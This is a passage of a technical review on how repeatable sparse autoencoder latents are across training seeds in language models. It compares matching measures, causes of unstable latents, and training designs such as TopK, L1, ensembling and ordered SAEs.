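To test whether the unshared latents were mostly noise that researchers could discard, Paulo and Belrose had a language model explain each latent in two of the SAEs. They scored how well each explanation distinguished 100 text sequences that activated the latent from 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of explanations scored above 0.8.

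Latents that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, seemed to respond to single characters inside longer words and scored 0.56. A pair with a similarity of 0.97 responded to adverbs of frequency such as "often" in both SAEs. Paulo and Belrose chose the poorly matched examples because they scored high in one run and low in the other, so these examples show that a single run can miss an interpretable latent, but they don't show how often this happens.

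### Gemma Scope's single seed

A comparison between SAEs tests repeatability only if they started from different seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) had used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between Gemma Scope SAEs on adjacent layers, with positive results. Paulo and Belrose think those results probably depend on the shared seed. Adjacent layers have similar activations, so SAEs with the same starting weights could easily develop similar latents in the same positions. A match between them is therefore weaker evidence that the network has one set of features to find.

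### Higher agreement under an L1 penalty

Earlier work had found much more agreement. Leask and colleagues reported that 94% of latents had a match above their similarity threshold when they compared SAEs of equal width. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) also found that ordinary ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty learned similar latents from different seeds on GPT-2 small.

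Paulo and Belrose suggest that the difference arose because the earlier SAEs were smaller and used ReLU instead of TopK. The design seems to matter more than size or the matching rule. When Paulo and Belrose trained several designs on GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Braun and colleagues' dictionary began with 46,080 latents, more than the Pythia SAEs had, although only about 26,000 remained alive. The earlier studies' looser matching rule is also an unlikely cause, because Paulo and Belrose found that nearest-neighbour matching barely changed their shared fraction.

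The training objective can matter as much as the activation function. Braun and colleagues also trained end-to-end SAEs. They inserted each SAE's output into the network and penalised the difference between the resulting next-token probabilities and the original ones, without requiring the SAE to reconstruct the activation vector. SAEs trained this way from different seeds learned quite different latents. When the loss also required the activations in later layers to match the original ones, the latents again agreed across seeds. Braun and colleagues infer that many sets of latents can produce the same predictions by different routes through the network.

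### The mean correlation coefficient

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that low agreement is a fault researchers can reduce and should report routinely. If latents are repeatable, an explanation written for one SAE can be reused for the next. Otherwise researchers have to repeat the work after every training run. They measure agreement with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which they take from research on separating mixed signals. For two dictionaries of n latents with decoder directions aᵢ and bⱼ,

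MCC = (1/n) × the largest possible sum of |aᵢ·bⱼ| / (‖aᵢ‖‖bⱼ‖) over one-to-one pairings

The score is 1 if the dictionaries contain the same directions in any order. Unlike the shared fraction, it has no threshold and does not use the encoder. It also takes the absolute value of each similarity, so opposite directions count as identical. But a latent and its opposite are not interchangeable, since SAE latents normally have only positive activations. In the colour example, taking absolute values raises the score from 0.81 to 0.89 by pairing orange with run B's blue and run A's blue with lime. The effect should be small in hundreds of dimensions, where strongly opposed directions are less common.

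For their main result, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens and three seeds. TopK SAEs reached an MCC of about 0.80. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs agreed most across seeds, Gated SAEs came close, and ordinary L1-trained SAEs agreed less. This ranking is the reverse of Paulo and Belrose's.

Latents that activate more often agreed more closely across seeds, with average similarity among TopK latents rising from 0.51 in the least frequent group to 0.96 in the most frequent. Matched latents with similar decoder directions also tended to have similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model write explanations for matched latents and rate the similarity of each pair from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

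### When theory guarantees agreement

Song and colleagues support their case with a theorem about unique sparse codes. The theorem applies to dictionaries in which no two different codes with at most k active latents produce the same vector. If two such dictionaries both perfectly reconstruct a suitable set of inputs using at most k latents per input, they must be identical apart from the order and scale of their latents. TopK training encourages these conditions by fixing k and penalising reconstruction error.

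However, real SAEs are far from meeting these conditions. The theorem's set contains k × C(n, k)² inputs, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from n. With 16,384 latents and k = 20, that is about 10¹³³ inputs. Fewer inputs may be enough, but real SAEs also never reach the zero error that the theorem requires.

Language data also lack many of the feature combinations that the theorem needs. For example, if a child feature v occurs only with its parent u, the faithful dictionary {u, v} and the absorbed dictionary {u, (u + v)/√2} can both reconstruct the data exactly with at most two active latents. The data contain no inputs with v alone, which would rule out the absorbed dictionary.

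Song and colleagues also tested MCC on artificial data, where they could compare each dictionary with the true features as well as with other runs. With 16 features in 8 dimensions and SAEs of the right width, TopK scored 0.97 against the true features and an ordinary L1-trained SAE scored 0.63. By a rough calculation, two random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.6, so the L1-trained SAE's score is close to chance. The feature strengths also came from a normal distribution, which would make about half of them negative, and a single ReLU latent cannot represent a feature with both signs. This experiment is therefore weak evidence of how repeatable L1-trained SAEs are on language models.

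In the other artificial tests, SAEs disagreed both when they had too many latents and when they had too few. With 80 true features and 160 latents, the SAEs scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other. Several latents could represent the same feature almost equally well, and different runs learned different versions. With 800 true features and 80 latents, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

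Song and colleagues propose agreement between runs as a practical substitute for comparison with the true features, because the two scores rose and fell together in these tests. But the tests did not include parent and child features. If the loss consistently favours a dictionary with absorption, every seed could learn that dictionary, and the MCC would be high even though the parent latents were unreliable.

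### Why the reported figures differ

The table shows how much the main comparisons differ in method.

| Comparison | SAEs | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2, ReLU | Nearest decoder direction above a threshold | 94% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M MLP, TopK, 32,768 latents | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both similarities at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B MLP, 131,000 latents | As above | 30% |
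| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M residual stream, TopK, 16,384 latents | MCC | 0.80 |

MCC averages similarity across matched pairs, and even a pair with a similarity of 0.5 adds to that average, so an MCC of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of latents are shared. Song and colleagues report that 83% of their matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58. If the pairs average 0.80, between about 48% and 83% of them must exceed 0.7. Requiring the encoder directions to match as well could only lower that share, so the gap from 42% may be smaller than it looks.

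The measure probably does not explain the whole gap. In Paulo and Belrose's comparison, the average similarity was 0.72 among latents whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed and lower among the rest, so the overall average was below 0.72. Paulo and Belrose also found that more training increases agreement, but Song and colleagues got higher agreement with a sixteenth as many tokens, so longer training cannot explain the gap.

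The remaining possible explanations are the narrower dictionary, the different part of the network and the choice of settings. Song and colleagues tried a range of settings for each design and reported the one with the highest agreement, so 0.80 is an attainable level for this model rather than a typical one. They argue that agreement falls if k is too small or too large. If the values of k that Paulo and Belrose tried were all above the best one, this would fit their finding that raising k lowers agreement.

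The conflict over L1-trained SAEs is harder to resolve. Paulo and Belrose compared the designs on GPT-2 using the shared fraction, while Song and colleagues compared them on Pythia-160M using MCC, with the same width and number of tokens for every design. Because both the model and the measure differ, the studies' opposite rankings do not establish which design is generally more repeatable. Song and colleagues also found that their L1-trained SAEs had many rarely active latents, which lowered the average, so training choices that affect rare or dead latents could change the ranking. They attribute Paulo and Belrose's 30% figure to ordinary L1-trained SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose describe their own SAEs as TopK, the design that Song and colleagues recommend.

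### Three ways for latents to be the same

All these figures rely mainly on directions, but two latents can also resemble each other in when they activate or in what they do to the network's output. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish three kinds of similarity. Decoder similarity is the usual cosine. Activation similarity compares the latents' activations h₁ and h₂ across inputs:

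activation similarity = mean of h₁h₂ / √(mean of h₁² × mean of h₂²)

The activation similarity of two latents is a normalised product of their activations. It is 0 if the latents are never active together and 1 if their activations are always proportional. To measure causal similarity, a researcher removes each latent's contribution, records how the network's output changes, and computes the same kind of normalised product for the two sets of changes.

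Two extreme cases show that decoder similarity and activation similarity are independent of each other. In the first, an activation vector always points along g, with varying strength z. One latent represents it when z is at most 2 and another when z is above 2. Both latents have the decoder direction g, so their decoder similarity is 1, but they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0. In the second, the vector is z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. One latent adds zg₁ and another adds zg₂, so their decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 1. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases.

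Causal similarity can differ from both activation similarity and decoder similarity. If the rest of the network acted as a fixed linear map, causal similarity would equal the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two decoder directions after the map. For example, if u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, two latents with decoder directions along u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v have a decoder similarity of 0.98. If the later layers depend only on the v component, the two latents have opposite effects on the output, but matching by decoder direction would treat them as nearly identical.

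### A comparison that allows partial matches

One-to-one matching also fails if a latent in one dictionary corresponds to several in another. Suvorikova and colleagues allow for this with optimal transport, which finds the best way to move a quantity from one distribution to another. Each latent's weight is its share of the total energy, where energy is mean squared activation. A transport plan divides the weight of each latent in one SAE among the latents of the other, so that each receiving latent gets a total equal to its own weight. The best plan minimises the sum, over all pairs of latents, of the weight moved multiplied by 2 × (1 − similarity).

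Suppose a latent in one SAE splits into two latents with the same decoder direction. They divide its inputs between them, with the first carrying 60% of its energy and the second 40%. If we consider only these three latents, the plan assigns the original's weight in the same proportions. The activation similarities to the original are √0.6 ≈ 0.77 for the first and √0.4 ≈ 0.63 for the second, so only the first would pass a threshold of 0.7.

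The plan can also represent absorption. In the four-feature experiment, the child feature was present on a fifth of the parent feature's inputs. When the plan matches the faithful pair of latents to the absorbed pair, it therefore assigns 80% of the faithful parent latent's weight to the parent latent in the absorbed pair and 20% to the latent that absorbed the parent feature. Such percentages are harder to interpret in a full dictionary, where the weight can also go to any of the other latents.

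Suvorikova and colleagues usually add a penalty that spreads the weight over more partners, which makes the plan unique and allows confidence intervals. The penalty also keeps the cost above zero when they compare an SAE with itself. At one setting, the average cost on stories about animals was about 1.03 between different seeds and about 0.38 between an SAE and itself.

That experiment used TopK SAEs with 64 latents on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model. The next table shows how much the measured agreement depends on the kind of similarity used, with values averaged over pairs of five seeds.

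| Measure | Decoder directions | Activation patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, one-to-one matching | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Latents whose nearest neighbour has a similarity of at least 0.7 | 1.1% | 29–31% |

Out of 64 latents, fewer than one had a close counterpart by decoder direction, while about 19 had one by activation pattern. These SAEs are far too small to predict the gap in larger ones, but they show that two SAEs can share few decoder directions and still overlap substantially in when their latents activate. Suvorikova and colleagues did not measure causal similarity across seeds, so it remains open whether latents that match by direction or activation also have the same effects.

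Matches can also be lopsided. In each of two runs, one latent responded most strongly to words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the plan sent 99% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's weight. The second latent evidently covered most of what the first did and much else. Labelling latents only as "shared" or "unshared" would hide this difference.

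Suvorikova and colleagues extended the comparison to GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, using dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 latents. The strongest latents together carried about half of the energy but accounted for only 16–29% of the transport cost between seeds, while the weakest carried about a tenth of the energy and accounted for 28–40%. In these models, the strongest group had at most 16 latents, which often responded to punctuation and common function words. Scores that count every latent equally give the weak ones even more influence. On TinyStories-1M, without the spreading penalty, the transport cost was 0.86 with equal weights and about 0.7 with energy weights.

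## What the unstable latents are, and how training can be made more repeatable

Comparing two dictionaries measures how well they agree overall, but a researcher also needs to know which latents would turn up again in another run. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained the same SAE 96 times to find out. Each run trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents and k = 64 on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Every run used the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

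### The reappearance probability

A latent's reappearance probability is the chance that a new run will learn a similar latent. To estimate it, Gerasimov and colleagues take the latent from one run and search each of the other N runs for a latent whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. If X of those runs contain one, the estimate is

p̂ = X / N

With N = 95, the standard error of p̂ is about 0.05 for a latent that recurs half the time, and smaller for latents that recur almost always or almost never. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if p̂ is at least 0.95, which means it has a match in at least 91 of the 95 other runs, and unstable if p̂ is at most 0.05, which means it has a match in at most four. They used nearest-neighbour matching for these counts, and one-to-one matching gave almost the same results.

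The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, and the distribution had two peaks. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. For this setup, the paper reports 52% of latents as stable and 10% as unstable in one comparison, and 45% and 8% in another. By the first set of figures, the remaining 38% have an average reappearance probability of roughly 0.6. Comparisons of stable and unstable latents leave out this middle group.

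### How stable and unstable latents differ

Stable latents activated on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that frequently active latents are more consistent across seeds.

Stable and unstable latents also tend to respond to different things. For example, one unstable latent responds to words that begin with "Tro", while a stable one responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model explain each latent and scored the explanations with SAEBench's automated interpretability test. Perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable latents. Among latents with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 correctly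 sorted 88 of 100 latents into the two groups.

To compare how much stable and unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set the activations of randomly chosen latents to zero. They measured the loss of explained variance, then inserted the damaged reconstruction into GPT-2 and measured the rise in next-token loss. Because unstable latents activate less often, they removed four for every stable one. At the average frequencies, four unstable latents together activate 1.6 times as often as one stable latent, so their rarity cannot explain a smaller effect. Removing the unstable latents still did little damage by either measure, and much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

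This shows that unstable latents contribute little to the average over ordinary text, but they may still be important on the inputs where they activate. For example, a latent for words beginning with "Tro" could strongly affect predictions after "Trojan" and still hardly change the average.

### A subspace that recurs without its latents

Unstable latents could be noise, or they could be different descriptions of the same structure. For example, one person can describe a position on a flat map by distances north and east, and another by distances northeast and southeast. None of their axes match, but both pairs describe the same plane, as would any other two axes that aren't parallel.

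SAE latents normally have only positive activations, so it takes at least three latents to cover every direction in a plane. In the colour plane, one run might learn red, green and blue, while another learns yellow, cyan and magenta. Every colour is a positive combination of at most two directions from either set, so with an ideal encoder both dictionaries reconstruct every colour perfectly at k = 2. Yet each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other set, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the latents would count as recurring.

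Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such shared subspaces in the SAEs for GPT-2. They first calculated the effective rank of the decoder directions for equal numbers of stable and unstable latents. It was 59–65% of the full 768 dimensions for unstable latents, depending on the cutoff, and 80–81% for stable ones. Unstable latents are therefore concentrated in fewer dimensions, but still in the equivalent of 450 to 500.

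They then tested whether the same subspace recurs. From the unstable latents of run A, they found the r perpendicular directions that best summarise the decoder directions. If P projects onto those r directions and D holds the decoder directions of the unstable latents in run B, the share of D that lies in run A's subspace is

‖PD‖² / ‖D‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Run A's subspace captured nearly as much of run B's unstable latents as a subspace fitted to run B itself.

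Large subspaces overlap even by chance. A random 500-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space captures about 65% of a typical vector's squared length, so the test is more informative when r is small. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to identify one run's unstable latents from their decoder directions, then applied it to another run. Its F1 score was about the same on both runs, between 0.67 and 0.73 depending on the cutoff. If a tenth of latents are unstable, labelling every latent unstable would score only 0.18. This is further evidence that the unstable latents in different runs occupy a similar region of activation space.

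### An artificial example

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a crowded subspace can cause instability by building artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty features could point in any direction, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each input was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 unrestricted features almost perfectly with every seed, but the latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. Even so, the subspaces these latents spanned were more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

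Different choices of axes within the plane can't fully explain this result. With four evenly spaced vectors in a plane, every direction in that plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.71. Twenty latents spread around the plane would therefore almost always have a match at the 0.7 threshold. The match rate of 0.25 suggests that many of the latents also pointed partly out of the plane, so the SAEs probably mixed these features with others.

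Another test showed that the inputs still contained information about the 20 features. Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active and subtracted the contributions of all the other active latents. The remainder of each input should be close to one of the true features. Grouping these remainders into 20 clusters recovered the features' directions more accurately than the SAE had. But the method requires knowing how many features to look for, and putting the recovered directions into the SAE did not improve its reconstructions.

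### Concepts with more than one dimension

Some concepts may have no single correct set of latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that this would make seed dependence a natural result. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for days of the week, colours, temperatures and years form curves and surfaces, or manifolds. An SAE can represent a manifold with a small group of latents that are active together and whose directions span the space containing it, or with many latents that each cover one part. Different seeds can choose different axes for the space in the first case, or divide the manifold in different places in the second.

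Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of the model to see how they represent manifolds in practice. They reconstructed each manifold from a growing number of latents, adding the most useful first. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions that contain the manifold. The SAEs had therefore spread each concept over many partly redundant latents, rather than representing it with a small group that spans it. To represent calendar years, most designs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so activated once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

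This redundancy leaves room for different solutions. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that it explains earlier findings of seed dependence, but they did not test this by comparing seeds. Simple curves probably account for little of the measured instability. If two runs each cover a circle with eight evenly spaced latents, every latent in one run is close enough to a latent in the other to count as the same. In more dimensions, directions can differ more. For example, a direction halfway between four perpendicular axes has a similarity of only 0.5 with each.

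### Why some latents do not recur

Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the many local optima of the SAE's loss, which are dictionaries that no small change can improve. This explains how runs can learn different dictionaries, but not why some latents recur in nearly every run and others in almost none.

Too little training explains some of the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share of latents fell early and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share continued to rise slowly. Longer training therefore makes more of the middle group stable but still leaves some latents unstable.

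Rare features may account for some of that core. In an artificial experiment, Song and colleagues divided 800 features into ten groups of different frequencies and trained SAEs with only 80 latents. The number of latents for a group was proportional to its frequency raised to the power of about 1.4, so a group half as common as another got about 38% as many latents. Because so few latents go to rare features, each run can learn a different selection of those features.

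Widening the SAE had mixed effects on stability in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, whereas it should consistently help if a shortage of latents were the whole explanation. When they went from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. The rise may be partly because the wider SAE was undertrained. Activation frequency is also an imperfect guide to stability, because Paulo and Belrose found many unshared latents that activated more often than latents shared by all nine runs.

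Absorption is less likely to be the main cause, because agreement and absorption both fall as k rises. Paulo and Belrose add that both increase with longer training. Only the effect of width fits this explanation, since wider SAEs have more absorption and less agreement. Paulo and Belrose also found no absorption in their own SAEs, but they caution that the test was designed for the residual stream and may miss absorption in the MLP outputs they used. Absorption could still make a minority of latents depend on the seed.

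Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising k from 32 to 80 in their main GPT-2 setup increased the share of unstable latents from 5% to 12%. A choice between equally good axes explains this effect. Suppose most colours are close to pure red, green or blue. With k = 1, a dictionary of those three colours has a lower error than one of yellow, cyan and magenta, so different runs should tend to learn it. With k = 2 and an ideal encoder, the two dictionaries are equally accurate, so the loss does not favour either one.

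The subspace could also recur because each run learns different features within it, rather than choosing different axes for the same features. For example, one region of activation space might contain thousands of rare features for word fragments, of which each run learns a different few hundred. Combining runs would then reveal new features, whereas if the runs had only chosen different axes, it would add more descriptions of the same ones. Comparing the inputs that activate unstable latents in different runs would help distinguish these explanations. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their artificial model shows one way instability can arise and does not establish that every unstable latent arises that way. The most plausible account combines both causes, since rare features in a crowded region provide little evidence about which directions are right.

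### Changing the sparsity rule

Some SAE designs are much more repeatable than others. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. The HierarchicalTopK design in the table trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k.

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
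| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The L1-trained SAE is by far the most repeatable but reconstructs worst. The colour plane suggests why an L1 penalty might improve repeatability. Representing pure red takes a total activation of 1 with a dictionary of primaries, but 2 with one that combines yellow and magenta. If pure primaries are common, the penalty favours the dictionary of primaries even when both reconstruct perfectly. TopK with k = 2 does not distinguish between them.

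This ranking matches Paulo and Belrose's on GPT-2 but not Song and colleagues' on Pythia-160M, so it may depend on the network. Greater stability does not always come with worse reconstruction. JumpReLU at an L0 of 93 explains as much variance as TopK at an L0 of 80, with a third as many unstable latents.

Another option is to reweight the error. Unstable latents contribute little to the reconstruction, so Gerasimov and colleagues suspected that these latents represent directions along which the activations vary little and which therefore have little effect on squared error. They gave errors along those directions more weight, much as whitening does. This reduced instability but made reconstruction substantially worse.

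### Combining several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more repeatable dictionary from SAEs they had already trained:

1. Collect the latents from several runs, leaving out any whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with one already in the pool.
2. Estimate the reappearance probability of each latent in the pool.
3. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 latents with the highest probabilities, and train it for about 2 million tokens.

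The resulting SAE explained nearly as much variance as a standard one and had far fewer unstable latents. An SAE that started from the least repeatable latents reconstructed worse than one trained from random weights for the same number of tokens. On SAEBench, the repeatable SAE did slightly better than a standard SAE at one-latent classification (0.673 against 0.656) and automated interpretability (0.850 against 0.818). It did slightly worse on the two tests that switch off latents, SCR (0.258 against 0.269) and TPP (0.090 against 0.107).

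Pooling therefore seems to improve repeatability with little loss of quality, although it requires training several SAEs first. But even the brief final training made some latents less repeatable than they were before it. Lowering the reconstruction error evidently moves some latents towards directions that other runs do not share.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, keep all the latents from several SAEs instead of selecting among them. In naive bagging, they average the reconstructions of SAEs trained from different seeds. For eight SAEs, this is equivalent to one large SAE that contains all their latents, with every activation divided by eight. In boosting, they train the SAEs one after another, each on the error left by the previous ones, and add up the reconstructions.

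The table compares ensembles of eight SAEs with a single SAE that has the same total number of latents. Stability is each latent's highest cosine similarity to any latent in four repetitions of the whole procedure, averaged over all latents. The figures in brackets are explained variance.

| Network | Single wide SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 0.372 (0.946) | 0.745 (0.895) | 0.707 (0.961) |
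| Pythia-160M | 0.204 (0.987) | 0.731 (0.929) | 0.680 (0.998) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.268 (0.948) | 0.633 (0.974) | 0.583 (0.995) |

Ensembles clearly do better on this measure than one wide SAE, and boosting also reconstructs best. However, naive bagging doesn't change any latent's direction. It scores as more stable than one of its own members because each latent can be matched to a latent in any of 32 SAEs (four repetitions of eight) instead of four. The ensemble covers more of what different seeds can learn, but its individual latents are no more repeatable.

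Naive bagging also produces near-duplicate latents, which make a concept harder to remove. In an SCR test with professors and nurses, Gadgil and colleagues switched off the 20 latents most closely linked to gender. Naive bagging scored 0.021, the single wide SAE 0.047 and boosting 0.066. They suggest that naive bagging did badly because it had more than 20 similar latents for gender, so some remained active.

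### Tying the dictionary to data points

Another approach restricts which directions an SAE can learn. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. If the rows of A are activation vectors, the dictionary is

D = WA

where the weights in each row of W are non-negative and add up to one. Each entry then lies in the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every data point. A relaxed version allows entries to move slightly outside it.

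Fel and colleagues developed Archetypal SAEs for image models. For ordinary TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2, they found an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 between matched dictionary entries from different seeds. They interpret this as roughly half the concepts recurring, although it could also mean that most entries matched moderately well. They report that Archetypal SAEs are about as repeatable as older, more stable dictionary methods, and that the relaxed version reconstructs as well as standard SAEs.

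The constraint rules out directions that are unlike any real activation, but it can leave more than one solution. In the colour plane, red, green and blue are all real colours, and so are cyan, magenta and yellow, so either set satisfies the constraint. The benefit may also be hard to transfer to language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text activations and could not get competitive reconstructions.

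### Putting the latents in order

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend the Matryoshka SAE. A Matryoshka SAE has only a few nested levels, so latents within one level can swap places without changing the loss. The ordered SAE treats every latent as its own level. It minimises a weighted average of the errors from using only the first latent, the first two, the first three, and so on:

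p₁‖x − x̂(1)‖² + p₂‖x − x̂(2)‖² + …

Here x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the active latents among the first m, and the weights p sum to one. This favours SAEs that put the most useful latents first. Wang and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the best solution recovers the true features in order of frequency.

On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, ordered SAEs learned their latents in a more consistent order than Matryoshka SAEs. Their early latents also agreed better across seeds, but this advantage reversed somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents, and over the whole dictionary the ordered SAEs agreed less. They also had slightly worse reconstruction, so Wang and colleagues compared versions with similar losses. The method may suit a researcher who needs a small set of dependable latents. The consistent order is less valuable in itself, since matching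 can already pair latents in different positions.

### Whether a repeatable dictionary is a correct one

Checking whether latents recur across seeds can reveal problems that explanation scores miss. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the latents still got high-scoring explanations from a language model, but the share that recurred across seeds fell sharply. A latent that recurs is therefore less likely to be an accident of one run.

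But a dictionary can be close to correct without being very repeatable. In an experiment by Song and colleagues, SAEs with too many latents matched the true features better than they matched each other. A dictionary can also be repeatable without being close to correct. Wang and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with 100 known features in 80 dimensions. The table gives the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, over ten seeds.

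| Design | Between seeds | With the true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 |
| Matryoshka, fixed levels | 0.538 | 0.502 |
| Ordered SAE | 0.664 | 0.814 |

The TopK SAEs resembled each other more than they resembled the true features, so different runs must have shared some of their errors. Judged only by agreement between seeds, the ordered SAE would look slightly better than TopK, but it was much closer to the true features. The size of its lead may not be typical. It also had the lowest reconstruction error, which surprised Wang and colleagues and suggests that the other designs had not trained well. In a second artificial test, modelled on the one by Song and colleagues, the ordered SAE was about as repeatable as the other designs and had a higher reconstruction error.

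A procedure can also be repeatable because it has only one possible result. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time, as long as the variances along them differ. But in the colour plane it can give only two perpendicular directions, so it cannot recover the three primaries.

Absorption can also go undetected by the reappearance probability, which compares only decoder directions. Absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder direction correct, so the latent can count as stable even if it fails to fire on some cases it should, whether those cases are the same in every run or different in each. The L1-trained ReLU SAE was the most repeatable design in Gerasimov and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, but it had the most absorption of the seven designs that SAEBench compared on Gemma 2 2B.

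## Whether a sparse autoencoder can find one correct set of features

Early SAE researchers hoped for more than agreement between seeds. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a wide enough SAE might find a network's "true features", and Cunningham and colleagues hoped that a full list of them could help guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. Leask and colleagues call the units on such a list canonical if the list is unique and complete and none of the units can be divided into smaller ones. Researchers had earlier hoped that neurons or attention heads would be canonical units, but many neurons turned out to be polysemantic.

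A safety guarantee would need all three properties. An inspector who finds no latent for deception can conclude that the network has no such feature only if the list is complete. If the list is not unique, a second inspector could train another SAE and find the latent that the first SAE lacked. And if a latent combines several features, its label may leave out the one that matters.

Stitching, meta-SAEs and comparisons between seeds show that current dictionaries lack these properties. Whether a better SAE could have them depends on an argument with three premises:

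1. The network represents each activation vector as a sparse sum of features, each with one fixed direction.
2. The dictionary made of those features gives the lowest training loss.
3. Training finds the dictionary with the lowest loss.

If all three hold, the trained dictionary lists the network's features.

### Whether networks have one-dimensional features

Bhalla and colleagues found curves for concepts such as weekdays and years, which is evidence against the first premise. If the network uses position on such a curve as a single variable, no list of separate directions is correct.

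In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) reply that one-dimensional features can also produce curves. In the colour plane, fading from red to green to blue and back to red traces a closed loop, although the network has only three directions. The loop appears because the strengths of the features change together. Peng and colleagues report that small sets of latents reproduce the curves for dates and colours in embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The colour latents responded to hexadecimal colour codes and also to colours in ordinary text and images.

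This reply only weakens the objection. A loop is compatible with three features, six features or one circular variable, so we cannot tell from its shape which of these the network uses.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why a trained network would represent anything linearly. It considers a classifier whose inputs depend on hidden variables, such as the contents of a photograph. It assumes that the input preserves all information about these variables, that the labels depend on them through a linear map followed by a softmax (the usual conversion of scores into probabilities), and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. Let n′ be the number of independent combinations of the variables that affect the labels. If the layer has at least n′ dimensions, the part of its activations that the classifier reads must be a linear function of the variables.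 With fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear.

Either case could apply to a language model. It selects the next token from tens of thousands using a vector with at most a few thousand dimensions, and nobody knows how many independent combinations affect the selection.

If the variables are also sparse, and the linear map never sends two different sparse combinations to the same point, dictionary learning can in principle recover each variable. In Zhou and Klindt's artificial test, the average correlation between the recovered and true variables was about 0.86 when only one variable was active at a time, and lower when more were active. They say the largest gap in their account is whether a true sparse process lies behind real data, and that this may be a philosophical question that no evidence will settle. Leask and colleagues are also unsure whether canonical units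 exist.

### Whether the network's features give the lowest loss

Absorption and hedging are direct evidence against the second premise. In both cases, the SAE lowers its loss by learning latents that differ from the features in the data, even though those features are sparse, linear and one-dimensional.

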